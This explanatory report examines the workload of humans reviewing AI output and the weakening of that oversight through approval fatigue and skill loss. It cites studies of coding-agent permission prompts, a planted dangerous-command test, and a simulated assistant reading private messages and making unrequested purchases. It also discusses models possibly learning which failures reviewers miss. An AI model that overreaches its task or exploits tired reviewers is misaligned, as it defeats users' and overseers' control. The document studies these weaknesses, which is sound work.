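Much of this checking is arguably neither unpaid nor unfair. An employer who pays for an employee's time can assign checking as legitimately as writing. A user who verifies a medical answer is protecting her own health. Only 27% of the users in the Kenyan and Nigerian survey had a paid version of an AI tool, and for the rest, a little checking may be a fair exchange for free use. AI may also save more time than the checking takes. If a report takes 40 minutes to write by hand, but 5 minutes to generate and 15 to check, a person who does both saves 20 minutes.

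The points about salaries and self-interest answer the charge of exploitation well. But checking still takes hours, and a company that doesn't count them will overestimate what its AI saves. Whether AI saves time overall has to be measured, and the results are mixed.

Afroz and colleagues cite controlled studies in which AI made programmers more productive, especially less experienced ones. Ntampaka and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on professional writing in which weaker writers gained more from ChatGPT than stronger ones. They also cite another study from that year, in which workers using GPT-4, now long outdated, did markedly better on tasks within its abilities but markedly worse on tasks just beyond them. Most of the workers couldn't tell which tasks were which. Newer models can do far more, but people who can't tell where a model's abilities end still have to check everything or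 risk checking the wrong things.

Estimates of the time recipients lose are modest. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38% had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work from others. These recipients estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, which averages about 1.3 hours a month across everyone surveyed. If AI saves the average desk worker more time than that, it saves more time in total than workslop takes up. But the estimate relies on people's own guesses and doesn't include the time they spend checking what they generate themselves.

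*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. The paper's own survey of 239 practitioners suggests a reason. Respondents would willingly review AI-written code if someone had explained it, tested it and taken responsibility for it. Otherwise, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for and whether it is safe, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

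AI can also take over some of the reviewing. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the 2025 introduction of GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests automatically. Maintainers then processed pull requests from people more efficiently but took longer to review and merge those from bots. The number of pull requests rose sharply at first. Contributions from people later declined, while the increase from bots lasted. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool made reviewing more efficient but still added to the maintainers' burden.

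A tool can shorten each review and still increase a reviewer's total work. A maintainer who reviews 10 pull requests a week at 30 minutes each works for five hours. If a tool cuts the time to 20 minutes but 18 pull requests arrive, she works for six. The additional changes may improve her project, so the sixth hour isn't necessarily wasted, but if she is a volunteer, it is another hour of unpaid work.

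The same problem affects trials of AI's effect on productivity. If one person generates a report and checks it, timing them until the report is ready accounts for both the time AI saves and the time spent checking. If somebody else checks it, the trial has to time that person too. Suppose AI saves the sender of a report 30 minutes, and each of ten recipients spends five minutes working out which parts to believe. The recipients lose 50 minutes in total, but a trial that timed only the sender would record 30 minutes saved.

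## Which parts of a review tool create the work?

Two tools can show the same AI-written report and create very different amounts of work for the reviewer. One shows the source of each statement beside it and lets the reviewer correct mistakes in place. The other shows only the report, so she has to find the sources herself, and she must open a new window and give a reason for every correction.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents falls almost entirely on users. Companies and policymakers urge people to review outputs and double-check for mistakes, but hardly any products include what people need to do this well. It is a position paper and doesn't measure the burden. Depending on how the tool works, an instruction to "double-check" can mean a dozen small tasks.

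### Working out what to check

Reviewers first have to learn the criteria for approving or rejecting an output. Suppose a clinician's screen has two buttons, "approve" and "reject", and the AI-drafted note leaves out a detail that probably doesn't matter. Unless someone has told her which omissions are acceptable, she has to find the policy, ask a colleague or guess.

British social workers lack a clear standard for checking the output of software that transcribes and summarises their meetings. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied the software's use across 17 local authorities. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking an output and others spent hours. The length and sensitivity of the documents may explain some of this difference, but Parker also finds it unclear how much checking the outputs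 need. Without a standard, a conscientious social worker can't tell when she has checked enough.

The social workers had caught some glaring errors, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder to spot. Someone might find it by comparing dozens of summaries about men and women, but not by checking one summary at a time.

Missing context slows reviewers down. In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some decision-makers said they saved little time as a result. Because the designers left out references,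 a decision-maker who doubts a sentence has to search the whole transcript for the passage behind it.

When the AI is an agent, the reviewer may also have to reconstruct what it did. If an agent raises a project's budget from $4,000 to $4,400, she needs to know whether it found a new invoice or counted an old one twice. The trace may contain the answer, but reading a long trace adds to her work. Programmers have a related problem when an approval prompt shows a command but not its effects.

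### Entering the decision

Once the reviewer has made up her mind, the tool's forms and buttons determine how much work it takes to record her decision. Prefilled text saves typing when it is right, but when it is only nearly right, she has to read it, find the faulty part and replace it. If the evidence is in one window and the form in another, she also has to copy names and dates between them, and may introduce errors.

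Rejecting an output can take many more steps than approving it. Suppose approval takes one click, or about two seconds, while rejection requires a category, a written reason and a second confirmation, which take about 90 seconds. The reviewer who flagged 25 of 200 outputs would spend over 37 minutes entering her rejections and less than six entering her 175 approvals. In the experiment with 2,784 people, extra effort made participants less likely to correct a wrong label, so these steps can also change the outcome of a review.

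Employers can also influence reviewers by setting targets. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that it sets none for IPIC, a tool that recommends immigration actions for staff to accept or reject. Even without targets, reviewers using any such tool could still favour one answer because it takes fewer steps.

Extra steps are sometimes worthwhile. A written reason may help developers fix the system, and a second confirmation can stop someone from deleting a folder by accident. If an action is irreversible, there is a good case for making approving it slower than rejecting it. The extra work is much harder to defend when nobody reads the reasons, or when every action needs confirmation regardless of the stakes.

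### All three costs in one call centre

In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how such demands combine at a Chinese power company's call centre. They visited for a week and interviewed 13 representatives, whose job was to answer calls, look up information in several databases and fill in a form for each request. A new AI assistant transcribed each call as it happened, labelled the customer's emotions, drafted a description of the problem and prefilled parts of the form.

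The assistant took over some tiresome work. The transcript appeared about a second after the customer spoke, so representatives could scroll back for an address instead of memorising it or jotting it down. One said, "I really can't do without it." When a headset failed and a representative could no longer hear the customer, the transcript let them continue the call.

But the representatives had to learn when not to trust the assistant. It struggled with strong accents and Cantonese, confused words that sound alike, and could stop transcribing 10 or 15 minutes into a call that lasted over 30. It also split phone numbers into fragments, so representatives had to enter them by hand. Qin and colleagues count the fragmented numbers as a learning burden, but the retyping is closer to a compliance burden, because a representative who has learned to expect the fragments still has to type the number.

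The forms created more compliance work. The assistant's drafts were wordy and generic, while the company expected its own standard terms, so representatives had to cut and rephrase the drafts. One team leader with ten years' experience said that a sentence or two was sometimes enough to describe a request, and that typing it himself might have been faster than trimming the template.

Clicking on the address field always opened a window of suggestions, where the team leader went through several steps to select an address and then added the details by hand. To correct anything, he had to go back through the same window. He couldn't safely skip the check, because the system used the address to choose a power supply unit, and a mistake there affected who got the job later.

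Unnecessary text also frustrated representatives under pressure, when it obscured the details they needed. Most ignored the emotion labels, which produced false alarms, apparently because they depended on how loudly someone spoke. But the assistant also spared representatives the strain of remembering details during a call, and Qin and colleagues could not tell whether the psychological burden had risen or fallen overall.

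The study can't show how much time the assistant saved or added, because the researchers did not time the work or analyse the software's logs. All 13 people worked at one regional centre, six of them had four months' experience or less, and being observed may have changed how they behaved. The lead author belonged to the customer service department, although researchers from outside it collected and analysed the data. All the quoted complaints about the forms come from one team leader, so it is unclear how many of his colleagues also found typing faster.

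### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Some of the strain comes from the attention a tool requires. When an alert about one task interrupts another, the reviewer has to remember where she was. Watching for rare faults is also tiring because she has to keep paying attention while almost nothing goes wrong.

In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies, 41% of them in leadership roles, according to Search Engine Journal. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had at some time suffered mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The researchers call this "AI brain fry". People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches.

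Workers with heavy oversight duties reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that reading and interpreting an AI's text counted as more oversight than having an agent complete administrative tasks. Workers with "brain fry" reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of workers without it.

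In the same survey, workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, and brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. One of the researchers said in Isarta's *Brain Fry* that the fatigue goes away when people take a break.

Isarta also reports that workers rated their own productivity at 3.3 out of 5 with one AI tool, 4.1 with three, and 3.7 with four or more. People with four or more tools still rated themselves higher than people with one, although Rogelberg writes that productivity "plummeted" at that point.

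All these figures are correlations between people's own answers. Overseeing AI may well tire people, but people in demanding jobs may also have more AI to oversee, and people who are already exhausted may find the same amount of oversight heavier. The 39% comes from workers' reports of their errors, not from a count. The question about brain fry covered using AI as well as overseeing it, so the 14% must include people whose fatigue had little to do with review. BCG also advises companies on AI projects, as The Decoder points out, so it has a commercial interest in problems that better management could solve.

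### Taking the blame

A tool can also make a reviewer responsible for things she can't control. The log may have her name beside every approval, or she may have to tick a box confirming that she verified the output. Neither feature gives her more time or information.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, which protects the technology at that person's expense. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

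One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who mostly monitored this kind of plane suddenly had to fly it. One of them raised the nose, although pilots need to lower it to recover from a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

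American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but argues that they took the blame for a failure that the plane's design also contributed to.

Operators also took the blame for the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which newspapers attributed mainly to human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

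The operator doesn't always get the blame for an accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while the technician's screen showed an error suggesting that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer.

Elish's example closest to an approval prompt is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015. The driver would have to click the turn signal to approve an automatic lane change before the car made it. The click takes almost no effort, but if the car then hits something, the driver will have approved the lane change.

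Elish studied public blame and did not measure how operators felt, so calling the moral crumple zone a psychological burden is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a reviewer has to work knowing that an employer or a newspaper may blame her even for an error she had no means of understanding. Parker reports that social workers take full responsibility for their transcription tools and may face professional consequences for errors they miss.

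### One case file, minute by minute

The Home Office pilot is a realistic setting for adding up these demands. Decision-makers with AI summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. These figures, based on times participants logged themselves, imply that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The tool became operational in April 2026, and decision-makers must still read all the evidence, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page.

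Suppose a caseworker spends 49 minutes on one file. The applicant described two visits by armed men, in March and May 2021, but the AI's draft mentions only the March visit. The review tool and the division of the minutes are invented for this example, but the draft lacks page references, as the Home Office's summaries did.

| What the caseworker has to do | Minutes | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|
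| Read the draft and the transcript | 30 | None (ordinary casework) |
| Look up whether a missing event counts as a serious error | 2 | Learning |
| Find the passages behind four statements in the draft | 6 | Learning |
| Work out whether the AI merged the two visits or the applicant changed his account | 2 | Learning |
| Add the second visit and cut repetition from the draft | 3 | Compliance |
| Enter the same correction on a prefilled form in another window | 1 | Compliance |
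| Write a reason for the changes and confirm them twice | 2 | Compliance |
| Find her place again after an alert about another file | 1 | Psychological |
| Reread the account of the threats, for fear of blame, before signing that it is accurate | 2 | Psychological |
| Total | 49 | |

Reviewing the draft takes 19 minutes on top of the reading: ten minutes of learning costs, six of compliance costs and three of psychological costs. The caseworker still finishes 23 minutes sooner than she would have without the draft. A log of clicks and edits would record most of the compliance work, but it might record only an open document while she searches the transcript. Minutes are also a poor measure of psychological costs, since she may keep worrying about the file after she signs it.

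The 49 minutes don't include other people's time. In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The average saving was therefore about 21 minutes per summary produced (91% of 23). If a specialist's check took longer than that, the tool saved no time overall. The Home Office's evaluation does not give the length of these checks.

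The caseworker could also have clicked "approve" as soon as she finished reading. She would have spent 30 minutes on the file instead of 49, but the second visit would be missing from the summary. An official who relied on that summary could mistake the applicant's mention of a visit in May for a change in his story.

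## Why do reviewers start approving without checking, or stop reviewing?

The caseworker who approves her file as soon as she finishes reading saves 19 minutes, and she may never hear about the visit missing from the summary. Reviewers who are neither lazy nor unusually trusting can still give unchecked approvals, which means approving something without examining it. They may reasonably judge that checking isn't worth the effort, have too long a queue for the hours available, be tired, or have gradually lost the skills and colleagues they need to check well.

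### When a check isn't worth the reviewer's time

A reviewer who considers only her own interests will check an output when:

(chance of a fault) × (chance of catching it) × (her own loss if it slips through) > cost of checking

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are faulty, a check catches 70% of the faults, and the reviewer spends an hour on repairs and apologies for each fault that slips through. A check then saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.84 minutes, so it is worth her time only if it takes less than about 50 seconds. Her employer may lose much more from the same fault, say the equivalent of 1,000 minutes in refunds and lost customers, and would want her to spend up to 14 minutes on the check. A three-minute check is therefore well worth doing for the employer, even though it takes the reviewer more time than it saves her.

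*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She will accept a less accurate answer than her own if the effort she saves outweighs the accuracy she loses. For example, if the effort is worth 1 and the difference between a right and a wrong answer is worth 10, she will accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, even though she would be right 89% of the time on her own. Telling her more about the AI's accuracy wouldn't change her choice, because the rule already assumes that she knows it.

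Holstein and colleagues then tested whether changing the payoffs changes behaviour. They had 180 people classify 30 distorted images with an AI's advice. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. Another earned £0.03, plus a £0.06 bonus for working out the right answer themselves when the AI was unsure. The second group followed bad advice less often and gave better final answers. But when a third group could earn a flat £0.03 bonus on every image, people sacrificed accuracy to earn the bonus.

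Two other sets of experiments found similar effects. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people relied less on wrong AI answers when they were offered a larger bonus for doing the task properly. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when money depended on their answers. These were small payments for short tasks, and employees also have a reputation and a conscience to consider. Still, the experiments suggest that careless acceptance isn't a fixed weakness of human attention.

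People also describe making this calculation. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some skipped checks knowingly, but others didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. A theory of deliberate choice doesn't explain those lapses.

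### What happens as the AI gets better

The same reasoning has an odd consequence when AI improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who keeps checking until another minute would cost more than it saves. In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, or 600 to deal with if it slips through. Lijo's formulas then give these results:

| AI's error rate | Time spent checking each output | Outputs that still contain a fault |
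|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves eight minutes per output but lets through just as many faults. The final work improves only once the error rate falls below 0.85%. At that point she stops checking altogether, which is the right decision, at least by this accounting.

The example assumes that the reviewer cares about all 600 minutes. If she bears only 60 of them, she will stop checking once the error rate drops below 10%, long before her employer would want her to.

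She also has to know the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, somebody would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no faults. Few reviewers are likely to do that before they relax, and a reviewer who overestimates the AI will work faster and let more faults through. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each business brief. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. The test supports the logic of the model but did not directly measure how people behave.

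### Small differences in skill, large differences in behaviour

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) considers a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to an AI and check. In an illustrative example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A correct result is worth 14 points more than a wrong one to the worker, and 26 points more to the institution.

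Delegating to the AI without checking its work lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 points. If delegating saves her effort worth 2 points, she still gains 0.6 overall. The institution loses 2.6 points from the extra failures. It recovers 0.6 because it bears 30% of the burden of her effort, so it ends up 2 points worse off, even though the worker has not misjudged the AI or trusted it too much.

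Checking changes the calculation for workers who are good at finding errors, and a tiny difference in that ability can greatly change what they do. A faster worker, who loses only 1 point by doing a task manually, does every task by hand if her checking ability is just below a certain level. Just above that level, she delegates every task and catches about 35% of the AI's errors. Her success rate barely changes, from 75% just below the level to about 74% just above it.

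In the basic model, as a worker becomes less able to find errors, she gradually puts less effort into checking until she stops. If even a brief check takes effort to begin, she can stop suddenly instead. This second case is probably closer to a real review tool, where the reviewer may have to open another window and find the right passage before she can check anything.

Huang and colleagues also find that a more accurate AI can make results worse, because some people who are quick at the task but poor at checking will stop doing it themselves and delegate it to the AI without checking the result. The researchers describe their analysis as structural rather than empirical, so it shows that this behaviour can arise without any bias, but not how often it does.

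### More requests than time

A reviewer who wants to check everything may not have time. At three minutes each, 240 requests take 12 hours. If her employer has set aside two hours, she can spend 30 seconds on each request, or read 40 properly and approve the other 200 unread.

Reviewers can miss most faults whether they check every request briefly or check a sample thoroughly. Suppose a three-minute check catches 70% of faults, and each extra second finds less than the one before, as in Lijo's model. Spending 30 seconds on every request would catch about 18% of the faults, while spending three minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen requests would catch about 12%. But if reviewers need the first 20 seconds to open and understand each request, the 30-second reviews catch only about 7%, fewer than the thorough checks of 40 requests. In each case, reviewers miss more than 80% of the faults.

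Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the general condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Naito has not calibrated this condition for any institution. The best evidence Naito cites for what happens when reviewers have too little time concerns patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A promotion may change other parts of the job too, but it is unlikely to make an experienced examiner worse at judging patents.

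If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortage by 2.6 years. The work can also jump suddenly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito's argument is about institutions that accept work from anyone. An employer that controls how much its own AI produces can slow the AI down instead of hiring more reviewers.

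A sensible reviewer would choose her 40 requests according to the risk of an error in each draft. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a reviewer who estimates that risk at a glance and checks only the drafts where it exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the queue, because every minute she spends on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. It is lower if errors do more harm or if she is better at finding them.

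In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common. These drafts take longer to deal with, so the queue grows and the reviewer's time becomes more valuable. The chance of error above which she checks a draft therefore rises from about 11% to 33%. She now approves a draft with a 30% chance of error unread, although she would have checked it when the queue was shorter. They derived this from assumptions, not from observing reviewers. Still, their result suggests that managers shouldn't assume reviewers have become complacent when they check less during a busy period.

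Time pressure also changes what workers choose in the model by Huang and colleagues. When time is limited, some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer can, and those who are poor at checking delegate it without checking the result.

### Fatigue

Reviewers can also run out of attention before the end of the working day. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts. Some systems escalate items, sending them to a person instead of deciding them automatically. Approval fatigue makes this a problem because each escalated item may leave the reviewer less alert for the next.

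Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan had labelled 42 of them as safe and 83 as needing approval or blocking. A program scored the risk of each action, allowed those below a threshold and escalated the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r*, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, followed this formula:

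r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action during the first 25 reviews. By the 45th review, the chance of stopping one has fallen to 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
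|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The program is safest when it escalates some actions to the reviewer but not all of them. She can stop dangerous actions that the program would otherwise allow, but if it escalates too many harmless ones, she is already tired when a dangerous one arrives.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the peak follows from that assumption. The percentages of danger let through are high partly because Turan chose many actions that are hard for the program to judge. Turan also had three reviewer "personas" label the actions, to see how far reviewers disagree about risk. One called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45, but all three were AI models, not people. The simulation is best read as an argument that harmless prompts make review worse if attention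 declines with use, and a company can't use it to work out how many prompts are too many.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results.

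Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. If fatigue were the main problem, they should have done worse as the session went on. The researchers had shown them their results between the two halves, which may have made them more careful, and six tasks are far fewer than the hundreds of prompts Turan had in mind. The experiment doesn't rule out approval fatigue, but it does show that people can become better reviewers during a session.

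A single good result may make reviewers careless before they have had time to tire. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 tasks came from just six people, so the pattern may not hold.

A reviewer might not notice that she is checking less carefully. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that relies on reviewers to say when they need a break will probably hear from them too late.

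### Losing skills and experienced people

A break restores a reviewer's attention but not their skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice but still has to take over in the hardest cases. Someone who delegates her work to an agent has fewer chances to look for evidence or compare explanations. A beginner may never learn to do the task well enough to judge the agent's work.

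Reviewers can then fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time when the agent is right, but they fail on hidden faults like the ones Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

Experts who cannot keep up with reviewing sometimes "let it go". *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) reports this from an industry panel in New Zealand and talks with organisations. An employee with little knowledge of a subject can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Tate and Yang say that authors used to do about 80% of the work on a document and reviewers 20%, and that these shares have now reversed.

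A reviewer can go from doing a small share of the work to doing most of it without working any longer. If an author used to spend 16 hours on a report and a reviewer spent four, the reviewer did 20% of the work. Once AI cuts the author's time to half an hour, the reviewer's same four hours make up 89% of it. She becomes overloaded when more reports arrive or when each one needs more correction, and Tate and Yang describe both.

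Tate and Yang report burnout and high turnover among experts in these organisations. They warn that if the experts resign, employers may replace them with junior colleagues who are more willing to trust AI-generated work and sign it off quickly. Companies that hire fewer juniors will also have fewer people to train as the next experts. The article is a commentary, not a formal interview study, and gives no numbers for resignations or replacements.

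Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could affect the AI itself. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, and often judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired reviewer may approve a fluent explanation that an alert one would have questioned. If developers count her approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. A model might also learn which failures people tend to miss. The next reviewer then sees less reason to look closely, and her approvals go into the training data too.

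The evidence for this chain of events is uneven:

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of AI weakens people's skills | Partly measured | Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from several fields, some of them preliminary |
| Less skilled reviewers miss more faults | Measured on a small scale | In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, six beginners fixed 17% of hidden faults and seven advanced programmers 57% |
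| Overloaded experts leave | Reported, not counted | Tate and Yang heard this from organisations |
| Junior replacements approve more readily | Inferred | Tate and Yang present it as a risk |
| Developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI | Established practice | Mitchell and colleagues cite technical and industry sources |
| Careless approvals make later outputs harder to check | Inferred | Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" |

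Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a long plan is still running. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

The programming experiment partly supports both sides. Participants did better after seeing their earlier results, so people can adapt when they find out what they missed. But participants with more experience of AI agents fixed no more hidden faults than those with less. Outside a laboratory, a reviewer may use an agent for months without anyone telling her which of her approvals were wrong.

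## What has happened with approval prompts in coding agents?

Coding agents are the best-documented case of approval fatigue in AI companies' own products. The software records which prompts users accept, and Anthropic has published its figures and changed its product in response. Programmers can judge an agent's requests better than most people can, so if approval prompts work badly for them, they will probably work worse for everyone else.

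### What the user has to judge

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer, where it can read and edit files and run commands. Originally, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it could read freely but had to ask before changing a file or running most commands.

To judge a command, the user needs to know what it does, which files it will affect, whether she can undo it and whether it belongs to the task she set. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that programmers usually have the expertise for this, such as knowing that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. Anthropic did not expect the same of people who use Cowork, its agent for office work, so it ran that agent's code inside a sealed virtual machine instead of relying on them to judge commands.

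Even an expert may learn little from an approval prompt. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. To know what she is approving, the user has to read the file. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's agent, Codex, to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense script of several commands, with an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. A user in a hurry could have chosen that option and let Codex make many later edits without her approval.

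### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. The company had warned of approval fatigue in October 2025, and later wrote that the problem had appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. It sees the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

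The approval rate can't establish this by itself. If 99% of an agent's proposed actions are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, which is more than Claude Code's users did. Two reviewers with the same approval rate can also differ greatly in how many harmful actions they stop. Suppose each answers 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful:

| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
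| Harmful actions refused | 9 | 1 |
| Sound actions refused | 61 | 69 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 90% |

People refuse sound actions for many reasons, such as changing their minds or preferring another method, so the refusals don't measure how many dangers they noticed.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, and someone who has just approved a plan has little reason to refuse the steps that carry it out.

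The approval rate also leaves out people who no longer receive prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If the users who switch them off are mostly those who were approving everything anyway, the remaining prompts go to more careful users, and the approval rate understates how common it is to approve everything.

### Planted commands and time per decision

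Better evidence would come from miss rates on actions known to be harmful, the time people spend on each decision, and changes in both over a session. Anthropic has since measured miss rates and how they change over a session. For a coding study, it had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

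Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence of unchecked approval than the 93%, but it probably doesn't give the miss rate for programmers at work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, which was only an assumption in the previous section's simulation. However, Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

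*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured the time per decision, which Anthropic did not publish, among people without software backgrounds. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually took an average of 142 seconds for all 18, or about eight seconds per prompt. They allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions and refused about 6% of the necessary ones.

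Some of the misses are debatable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers might welcome it. Without that action, the miss rate falls to 32%. The participants approved about 73% of all prompts, a far smaller share than Claude Code's users, but a perfect reviewer would have approved 61%, because seven of the 18 actions were overreaching.

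### What practitioners say they do

Programmers' own accounts suggest that they limit the attention they give to approval prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some concentrated on one detail, such as the file name (31.8%).

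Most respondents (76.6%) took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. But a request like `python3 setup.py` can be dangerous without standing out, so skimming the rest is not always a sensible use of time. In Anthropic's experiment, most people approved even a plainly dangerous command.

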